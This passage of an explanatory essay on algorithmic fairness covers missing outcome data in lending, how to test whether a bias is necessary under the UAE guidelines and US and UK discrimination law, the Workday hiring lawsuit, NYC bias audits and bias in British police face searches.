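Group A's rate could therefore be anywhere from 73% to 100%, and group B's anywhere from 47% to 100%. The lender's records are consistent with a rate for group B anywhere from 53 points below group A's to 27 points above it. Counting only approved applicants doesn't help, because it makes the rate 100% for both groups by definition. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that checking for equal selection rates requires no outcome data. A lender can always check that criterion, though it may not be the right one for loans.

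Accuracy figures have the same weakness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that these figures may be too high where accuracy matters most, for example if the people whom judges denied bail would not have reoffended.

The most reliable remedy is to approve some people at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the people Monedo had accepted normally. Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40% of applicants. If the random sample reflects the same pool, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the people it refused would have repaid.

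Suppose the invented lender approves a random tenth of the people it would otherwise refuse, 200 from group A and 100 from group B. On average, 60 from group A and 10 from group B would repay. The lender could then estimate that group B's true positive rate is 90%, with a margin of about 85% to 96%. The other 230 loans would go bad, harming both the lender and the borrowers. The estimate assumes that future applicants resemble these ones and that the random loans have the same terms as ordinary loans.

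A cheaper method, which researchers have used to study judges' bail decisions, compares lenient and strict decision-makers. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 files from group B at random. The strict officer approves 400, of whom 380 repay, and the lenient one approves 600, of whom 470 repay. The lenient officer's 200 extra approvals produced 90 extra good loans, so about 45% of the applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve would repay. This works only if files are assigned at random and the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. It also provides no information about the 400 applicants whom both would refuse.

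Lenders can also infer the missing outcomes from the files. Kozodoi and colleagues tested several ways of doing this when training a model. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter worked worst, with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.80 for ignoring refused applicants. Their own method reached 0.82, a modest gain. Inference was more useful for testing. Their estimate of a model's AUC was typically off by 0.12 when they judged it only on accepted borrowers, but the error fell to 0.01 when they used old scores to assign likely outcomes to refused applicants.

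That greatly improves estimates of overall accuracy, but it doesn't establish fairness between groups. Most such methods assume that the file contains everything relevant that influenced the earlier decisions, which *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls selection on observables. This assumption fails if an officer refused someone because of a remark that nobody wrote down.

Old scores can also be wrong about just one group. The lender refused 100 people in group B with a score of 55% and 900 with a score of 5%. If it trusts these scores, it will infer that 100 of these 1,000 people would have repaid and that its true positive rate is 90%. If the 900 actually had a 25% chance of repaying, 280 would have repaid and the true positive rate would be 76%. The lender has never approved anybody with a score of 5%, so it has no repayment records that could reveal the mistake.

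### Which fault does the most damage

Ceccon and colleagues compared underrepresentation, label bias and proxies by deliberately corrupting training data from five tabular datasets and two medical-image datasets. They either removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group or changed the same proportions of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times. The models included logistic regression, random forests and image-recognition networks, which were compared on selection rates, true positive rates and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases).

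These are the gaps in true positive rate, in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tables and for neural networks on the images. A higher figure is worse for the disadvantaged group:

| Dataset and trait | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | Proxy strength (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
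| Income, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Local crime rates, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Skin images, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing the whole group widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight cases, income by sex and chest X-rays. Even for income by sex, removing 80% of the women raised the gap by just one point. Changing labels did far more harm, especially where proxies were strong. Where proxies were weak, as in the COMPAS data, the model couldn't easily tell the groups apart, so bad labels for one group lowered the true positive rate of both, which is partly why the gap was small.

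In six of the eight cases where 20% of the favourable labels were wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out completely gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so they are only weak evidence for leaving anyone out, but they are a reason to check labels before adding records. Ceccon and colleagues urge developers not to use the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

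The comparison has other limits. Removing a fifth of a group and corrupting a fifth of its labels are not equally severe changes, and the corruption changed labels only in the direction that lowers the true positive rate. The test data were random samples of the original datasets, so they kept any label bias in those datasets. The experiments divided people into only two groups at a time and did not test missing outcomes.

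In medical imaging, a group's share of the training data affects accuracy for some groups but not others. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) varied that share from 0 to 100% while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on no images from that source.

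One explanation for why balancing data helps in some cases but not others is how differently a model represents the groups internally. Among people with the same true outcome, ε is the largest difference between the groups' representations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If developers retrain only the model's last layer, changing the groups' shares of the training data can change either group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus any change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02, the limit is four percentage points plus the overall change. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by the angle or type of X-ray raised accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference.

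This fits the results of Ceccon and colleagues. If income predicts repayment in the same way for both groups, a model can learn from group A's records most of what it needs to predict repayment in group B, but not if the groups differ in ways that matter for the task.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is less reassuring about demographic groups. It found that a model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were underrepresented in its training data. This is only a correlation, and older patients' X-rays may be harder to read. Accuracy can also vary with traits that nobody records. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used software to search for groups of skin images on which a model did poorly, and found a group of 738, only 17 of them positive, on which accuracy was 5%.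 The groups it found shared visual features but did not match patients' recorded demographics.

A model is hard to test on a group when the data include few records from it. In one set of chest X-rays described in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), the rarest diagnosis among Hispanic patients occurred in two people. When the researchers resampled the data 1,000 times to estimate their margin of error, 137 of the samples had too few cases to calculate some of the scores. Ceccon and colleagues recommend keeping scarce, carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups for testing. The lender would then reserve its 300 random loans for checking the model, since they are its only evidence about the people it refuses.

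## Non-operational bias

The UAE government's guidelines target only "non-operational" bias, meaning bias that is either "not a design feature" or not very important to the system's "stated purpose". They exclude other bias because they use a dictionary definition, "inclination or prejudice for or against one person or group", by which a lender that prefers people with steady incomes is biased.

The "or" makes this stricter than it looks. Failing either condition makes a bias non-operational, so a permitted bias has to meet both:

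| | Important to the stated purpose | Not important to it |
|---|---|---|
| Design feature | Operational, so permitted | Non-operational |
| Not a design feature | Non-operational | Non-operational |

A lender that deliberately turns away people with large unpaid debts is in the top left cell. Giving extra points to graduates of the director's old university would also be deliberate, but it has nothing to do with repayment. A telephone system that misunderstands callers with a regional accent is in the bottom right cell, because the fault is unplanned and benefits nobody.

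Non-operational bias differs from statistical bias, which means that an estimate is wrong in one direction on average, as when a score overstates everybody's chance of repaying by five percentage points. The invented lender's scores have no such error in either group, yet the lender approves 75% of group A and 50% of group B. Non-operational bias also differs from prejudice, which is an attitude, because software can disadvantage a group without anyone disliking that group. If a prejudiced manager wrote his dislike into the specification, the bias would be a design feature, and only the condition about importance would rule it out.

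### Four hard cases

Suppose a city uses software to give heating grants to households below an income limit. The city deliberately favours poor households. But if 75% of group B and 12.5% of group A fall below the limit, households in group B are also six times as likely to qualify, which nobody designed. If side effects like this counted as undesigned bias, nearly every decision system would break the guideline. It makes more sense to judge the side effect by the rule that causes it, so that favouring group B is acceptable if the income limit is. However, lenders can use the same reasoning to defend rules that favour one group over another.

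A life insurer that charges a 70-year-old more than a 30-year-old also passes, because it deliberately prices by age and age strongly affects the risk. But the definition forbids no traits, so pricing by race would also pass wherever death rates differed by race, which is roughly how American insurers defended themselves in the 1880s. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against charging men and women different premiums, even though women live longer on average. An operational bias can therefore still be unlawful or wrong.

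The amount of bias matters as well as the kind. For a warehouse job, a short reading test is important because staff who can't read a hazard label may get hurt. An essay would exclude many more immigrants without making the warehouse safer. The bias in the same test could even be operational with a pass mark of 50% and non-operational with one of 90%.

The hardest case is a useful pattern that nobody planned. Suppose a model learns that people who fill in the loan form after midnight repay less often. Using this pattern would help the lender but hurt nurses and others who work nights. The definition, read literally, forbids using it because it isn't a design feature. But the definition would also forbid most of what a trained model does, since AI systems, as the UAE government itself notes, "learn behavior and rules not explicitly programmed in". A developer could avoid the problem by declaring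 that the model is designed to use whatever predicts repayment, but then almost anything would be a design feature.

A better reading is that a learned pattern becomes a design feature when somebody has found it, considered whom it harms and decided to keep it. The guidelines don't state this, but they call for developers to test systems for "potentially prejudicial decision-making tendencies". They also suggest consulting the people affected when developers' assumptions about them could lead to non-operational bias. For example, a night-shift nurse could explain the midnight applications.

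### The lender's gap, by income

The invented lender's gap of 25 percentage points disappears when one separates its applicants by income:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income: applicants | 7,000 | 500 |
| High income: approved | 5,600 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| Low income: applicants | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Low income: approved | 400 (40%) | 600 (40%) |
| All approved | 6,000 of 8,000 (75%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |

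This is conditional parity, which means equal selection rates among people who are alike on some accepted factor L. For every value l of that factor,

P(D = 1 | G = A, L = l) = P(D = 1 | G = B, L = l).

The lender wants to conclude that the gap is operational. Income is a design feature if the lender chose to use it, and there is some evidence that it matters. Suppose income affects repayment the same way in both groups, and let h and k be the shares of high and low earners who would repay. The totals in the loan example then give 7,000h + 1,000k = 6,000 and 500h + 1,500k = 1,000, so h is 80% and k is 40%, which would make high earners twice as likely to repay.

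Conditional parity alone does not show that a decision rule is justified. A lender could approve everyone in the north of a city and nobody else, even though where people live has nothing to do with repayment. It would approve 100% of both groups in the north and 0% of both in the south. The rule would satisfy conditional parity by area perfectly but be useless for predicting repayment. Any rule based on a single input passes this test if that input is accepted as a legitimate factor, so assessors need to justify which factors they accept.

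An important factor can still be crude. A borrower's ability to repay depends on the income left after rent and other debts, and some people on low incomes have paid their rent on time for ten years. If the lender could identify these people from bank statements, it would not need to refuse 60% of low earners to achieve its purpose.

### Acceptable and unacceptable causes

Causal methods distinguish the paths by which group membership affects a decision. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a factor a "resolving variable" if group membership influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is a university that admits women less often because they apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. Someone who accepts department choice as a resolving variable would not call this gap discrimination.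 Unresolved discrimination remains if a causal path runs from group to decision without passing through such a variable. For the lender, accepting income as a resolving variable would excuse the path from group through income to refusal, but not a path through the applicant's neighbourhood.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that institutions publish a diagram marking each of these paths as allowed or forbidden before they use a system. An auditor then estimates the share of people who would receive a different decision if a change in their group affected it only through the forbidden paths. Publishing the diagram first prevents a lender from deciding after a complaint that the factor responsible was acceptable.

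They tested it on 10,000 invented loan applicants, using totals from Palestinian credit statistics. When gender affected approval only through debt and credit scores, which they had marked as allowed, the model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, and the measure was zero. When they added a direct penalty for women, the measure rose to 43%, above their limit of 5%. But when they left the direct path off the diagram, the measure was 1.2%, so a model that discriminated against women would have passed.

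So a lender can pass by leaving an arrow out of the diagram. The two experts who drew it also agreed less about which paths were acceptable than about which existed (0.74 against 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Another test, which penalised applicants over 55 as a stand-in for gender, is hard to interpret because age doesn't depend on gender in the equations that generated the applicants.

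### Necessity in law

American employment law has applied a similar test since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers. As the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts, neither was "significantly related to successful job performance". In the UAE's terms, they were design features not important to the purpose. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful even without proof of a discriminatory motive.

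Congress wrote this approach into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has three steps. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact, usually called a less discriminatory alternative.

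Credit regulations worked much the same way until July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) quotes the old official interpretation, which allowed a practice with unequal effects if it met a "legitimate business need" and no practice with less unequal effects could reasonably meet that need as well.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires an organisation whose rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage to show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". EU directives similarly require a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary". Courts applying these tests can weigh the harm against the benefit. A British court could reject a rule that saves a lender a few pounds per loan but excludes most disabled applicants, even if no other rule saved quite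 as much.

| Standard | What the organisation must show | Does a less biased alternative matter? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE guidelines | The bias is a design feature and important to the stated purpose | No mention |
| US employment statute | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Yes, if the employer refuses to adopt it |
| US credit regulation before July 2026 | The practice meets a legitimate business need | Yes, if it could reasonably meet the need just as well |
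| UK and EU law | The practice is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim | Usually |

The UAE definition arguably implies a search for alternatives anyway. If another rule would serve the same purpose equally well with less bias, the extra bias achieves nothing, so it is hard to see how it could be important.

### Equally accurate models

Such alternatives are common because many models can predict an outcome about equally well. Income, savings and rent records contain overlapping information, so a formula that relies mostly on one may predict as well as one that relies mostly on another. Training results also depend on the random starting weights and on which borrowers were in the sample. The models tend to agree about obvious cases but disagree about people near the threshold.

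Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that developers can use this freedom to choose a less discriminatory model without losing accuracy. Suppose the invented lender trains a second model that also uses rent records:

| | Current model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: good loans, bad loans | 5,400 and 600 | 5,350 and 550 |
| Group B: good loans, bad loans | 900 and 100 | 950 and 150 |
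| Total: good loans, bad loans | 6,300 and 700 | 6,300 and 700 |
| Selection rates | 75% and 50% | 73.75% and 55% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.75 |

If the loans are all alike, the lender earns the same from either model. The gap falls from 25 points to 18.75, so a quarter of the original gap was non-operational, meaning it did not serve the lender's purpose. The lender could have passed a conditional parity test by income without discovering this.

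The second model harms other people, because it refuses 50 more creditworthy applicants in group A and lends to 50 more people in group B who will default. It also lacks the current model's equal true positive rates and equal precision. An applicant whom only one of the models approves can reasonably ask why her loan should depend on which one the lender happened to train. Black, Raghavan and Barocas treat this arbitrariness as a serious concern.

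Model multiplicity, the existence of different models that perform equally well, makes it possible to test a lender's claim that a gap between groups is necessary. Finding an equally good model with a smaller gap disproves the claim that the whole gap is necessary. Failing to find one is weaker evidence for the claim, because the lender may have trained only a few models.

The lender may also find alternatives that only appear less discriminatory. If it trains 1,000 models and picks the one with the smallest gap on a test sample, that gap may be small only by chance, so the lender needs to check the model on new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, conclude that for this kind of reason the definition can't be purely numerical and has to include a standard of reasonableness. They also find limits on how efficiently a firm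 can search, but consider those limits weak. A lender could therefore be expected to make a reasonable search, though not to prove that no better model exists.

### Who writes the purpose

All of this depends on a purpose the organisation writes for itself. Under the UAE guidelines, an organisation that "determines the purpose of an AI system" counts as its developer, so the developer can set the standard by which others judge its system. If a lender stated its purpose as "fast loans to homeowners in the north", refusing tenants and southerners would be important to that purpose by definition.

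One reply is that a stated purpose is at least a public commitment. A lender that claims to care only about repayment can't later defend a rule that doesn't predict repayment, and one that states the purpose above has to defend it to customers and the press. Under the UAE principle, systems should also not discriminate "in a way that could have an adverse impact", whatever their purpose.

That reply is much stronger where someone else can reject the purpose. A British court can decide that an aim isn't legitimate, and an American employer has to show that its practice is related to the job. The UAE guidelines don't appoint anyone to review the purpose, so a carefully worded one could still excuse a lot of bias. A regulator could remove much of the problem by writing the purpose for a whole class of systems. For lending systems, it could be "to estimate whether the applicant will repay on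 the offered terms".

### The American dispute over disparate impact

In April 2025, while researchers were making necessity easier to test, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to limit disparate-impact liability, the law that requires the test. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that this liability violates equal treatment because it requires "race-oriented policies and practices to rebalance outcomes". According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*, the order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to ask courts to lift court orders already won on that basis.

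In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel illustrated the government's argument with the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009 because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. In the office's view, the law had pushed the city to discriminate against the people who passed.

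The office would make all three steps of a Title VII case easier for employers. A practice would only need to be "rational, convenient, or helpful", and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Workers would have to prove that the particular practice caused the gap, and that their alternative would work as well and cost no more. The warehouse's essay test would probably be allowed, since writing well is helpful in almost any job.

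Former leaders of the EEOC published a rebuttal on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that refers to effects. They accuse the Justice Department of relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and of offering no evidence that the law pushes employers into race-based decisions. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring, and fear that employers will use AI tools without checking that they are relevant to the job. The National Women's Law Center (2026) adds that the department's opinion disregards what Congress intended in 1991.

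The opponents have the better argument about the text, since "necessity" is a strange word for something merely convenient. The government's worry about incentives is more plausible. An employer with a low impact ratio can raise it cheaply by hiring to meet a quota, while validating a test takes time and money.

But under the opinion, an employer that compares the results of two equally good models by race could be in trouble whether it chooses or rejects the one with the smaller gap. The office regards a neutral choice as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to change the racial balance. It also regards refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact as a sign of intentional discrimination.

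On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer credit, removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July. A neutral factor now breaks the regulation only if it works as a proxy that somebody "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or harming a group. The midnight and northern rules would therefore break Regulation B only if the lender adopted them to keep out a protected group, even though the northern rule does nothing to predict repayment. The UAE guidelines would treat the northern rule as non-operational whatever the lender's motives.

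Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports the CFPB's argument that the Act, unlike statutes such as the Fair Housing Act, doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center replies that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs* and that regulators had read it as authorising such claims for fifty years. It also notes that borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws.

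The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in May to overturn the rule. Two of the other plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for discrimination. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court may well side with the CFPB.

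### *Mobley v. Workday*

Private lawsuits continue regardless of what the agencies do. The best-known one about AI hiring is against Workday, whose software employers use to sort job applicants. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023, alleging that employers using Workday's platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this step as low.

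Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Judge Rita Lin rejected this in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). In June she also let a disability claim go ahead, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The plaintiffs allege that the software uses employment gaps and similar signs as proxies for disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

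Whether a bias against employment gaps is operational probably depends on the job. A hospital may have good reason to prefer a surgeon who has performed surgery recently, but it is much harder to see why a year off for cancer treatment should count against a warehouse worker.

Workday bases much of its defence on such differences. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes filings of 10 November 2026 in which Workday asked the judge to refuse class status for claims that could cover millions of applicants and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that each employer switches on and configures the tools, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also notes that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

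Workday's other evidence is that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker than it sounds because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. One would need to compare how often older and younger applicants got these outcomes at both kinds of employer.

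The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she agrees that each job must be examined separately, applicants may have to argue about necessity and alternatives for one vacancy at a time, even where the same model scored the applicants for all of them.

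## Disclosing bias in a dataset

The UAE principle calls for organisations to "mitigate and disclose" the biases in their datasets. A lender can do either without the other, for example by correcting a bias without reporting it. The UAE government suggests a "Discrimination Impact Assessment" before release and at intervals afterwards, and recommends that organisations document which groups their systems may harm. But its fairness guidelines don't specify who should receive these documents, so a lender could keep them in its own files without disclosing the bias to anyone.

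### What a disclosure contains

The usual document for a dataset is a datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, modelled on the datasheets for electronic components. It covers why the data were collected, who is in them, where the labels came from and which uses to avoid. A model card documents a trained model in a similar way, and ideally gives its accuracy for each group. A bias audit reports an outside auditor's measurements. The technical file that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems includes datasheets where relevant, but it is mainly for the authorities.

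Suppose the invented lender publishes an honest entry, using figures from earlier examples:

| Question | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Who is in the training data? | Past borrowers. 5% belong to group B, compared with 20% of applicants. |
| What is the label? | "Repaid" or "did not repay". People we refused have no label. |
| Can the inputs reveal a person's group? | Yes. Of the applicants who answer yes to five particular questions, 95% belong to group B. |
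| Whom do we approve? | 75% of group A and 50% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.67. |
| How many approved borrowers repay? | 90% in each group. |
| What share of creditworthy applicants do we approve? | Unknown. Between 73% and 100% in group A, and between 47% and 100% in group B. |
| What have we done about any of this? | Nothing so far. |

Every answer is true, and the lender has disclosed everything it knows. But the next day it runs the same model with the same threshold, so it still refuses 100 people in group B who would have repaid.

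### How publication could help her

Publication helps this applicant only if somebody reads the entry, understands it, has some choice or power, and uses it. The chance that it helps falls at each step. Suppose a tenth of those 100 people read the entry, half of the readers understand it, 40% of those have another lender to try, and half of those apply there. Only one person would then apply to another lender, and that person might still not get a loan.

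A refused applicant would learn little about her own case, because the ratio of 0.67 describes 10,000 decisions and doesn't indicate whether she is one of the 100 people wrongly refused or one of the 900 who would have defaulted. Comparing lenders is also difficult, because one may publish selection rates and another only precision.

A bank that buys the lender's software has far more power, since it can change the outcome for many applicants at once by choosing a different model. But it may have no reason to switch if both models earn the same profit, because the bias then costs it nothing. A busy purchasing manager could also stop reading at "90% in each group". A regulator could order a change, but only if the law gives it that power and somebody reports the problem to it.

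### Cards with little in them

Buyers often have very little documentation to read. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that many models and datasets on Hugging Face, a large website for sharing them, lack comprehensive documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) automatically converted the site's model pages into inventories of each model's components and documentation, then scored the inventories for completeness. The average score across 97,940 records was 54 out of 100, and model-card documentation was among the weakest parts.

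*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable. Developers seem most likely to document what helps other engineers run the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a card, and half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words.

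Dataset cards have a similar weakness. Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 of them in 2024 and found that the section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about bias belongs, made up the smallest share of the text.

These figures probably understate how well commercial suppliers document their products, because they include many hobby projects that nobody will use to make a significant decision. But most of the figures measure whether a card has something under each heading, not whether the content is true. A card that read "the data may contain biases" could score well and still be useless to a bank.

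### New York's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary and notify candidates. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the summary covers the audit, the sources of its data and the impact ratios for different groups, and penalties start at $500. The audit covers race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability.

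The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer with the lender's ratio of 0.67 could post the figure and change nothing without breaking this law. Other discrimination laws still apply, however, and a low posted ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit. Employers therefore have an incentive to post nothing and risk a modest fine if the city notices.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, an employer that gives the software's score no more weight than an interview can generally conclude that the law doesn't apply. Employers published only nineteen audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024) by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders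 could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, had decided that it did not apply to them, or used no such software. Employers with bad results have the most reason to withhold them, so the published ratios probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

The city also enforced the law poorly. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department responsible, covering July 2023 to June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints.

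The department struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's bulletin, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. The bulletin adds that applicants often don't know that software is screening them. They can't complain about software they don't know about, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss the employers who hide the most. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

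Better enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily informative ones. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Drawing on published audits, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the areas that need attention. An audit that pools data from several employers can also hide a low ratio at one of them. A candidate who reads the notice and dislikes the ratio has little recourse, because the employer must explain how to request a different selection process but doesn't have to offer one.

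### A known bias in police face searches

In Britain, the people who first learned of a bias understood it and had the power to reduce it. They reduced it but later changed their minds.

British police use software to compare a suspect's picture with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month. The software gives each photograph a similarity score, and police can set a minimum score for the photographs it returns. An innocent person whose photograph it returns may become a suspect.

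The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests of this software with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, using a database of about 180,000 images. When a volunteer had no photograph in the database, any match was false. With a threshold of 0.8, the shares of such searches that returned a false match were:

| Person in the search image | Searches with a false match |
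|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The test included only 60 black women, each with several pictures, so a few chance resemblances could have affected the last figure. They are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches. The software then found the right person in 91.9% of the searches where that person was in the database, compared with 99.9% with no threshold. The higher threshold had its own imbalance, since the software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of black volunteers.

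*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month because forces complained of losing investigative leads. The council's documents show that the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14% under the higher threshold.

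That is a large operational drawback, but the figure includes wrong matches as well as right ones, so it doesn't show how many real suspects the police lost. The laboratory's results suggest that the police could use a higher threshold without losing many, although the laboratory's pictures were mostly good and blurred security camera images would be harder to match. The police had a reason to prefer the lower threshold, but the people it put at risk didn't know that the police could choose the threshold.

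Outsiders learned of the bias long after the Home Office did. Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, said in the parliamentary answer *Police: Biometrics* that the department received the first findings in March 2024 and the final report in April 2025. The department published an updated version in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

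The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) also reported the results unevenly. It put the software's success rate at over 99% but gave no figures for false matches, saying only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to include some groups incorrectly. The 9.9% figure appeared only in the full report.

The Home Office relied on human checks to protect people from these errors, and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the software. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) summarises a Guardian story on the inspectors' findings, which came out in November 2026. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied on matches too heavily. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces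 had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

The replacement software is late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in operation in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) says forces will get it "from next year". A newer version of the existing software was also available. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that the police version dates from 2020 and that the manufacturer has updated the software several times since.

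The government also plans to require independent bias tests and to create a watchdog that could seek court orders against forces that break the rules. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks what powers and resources the watchdog will have. Publication of the report probably helped to bring about this scrutiny, but it didn't lead to the replacement software, which the Home Office had already bought.

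### A duty to do something about it

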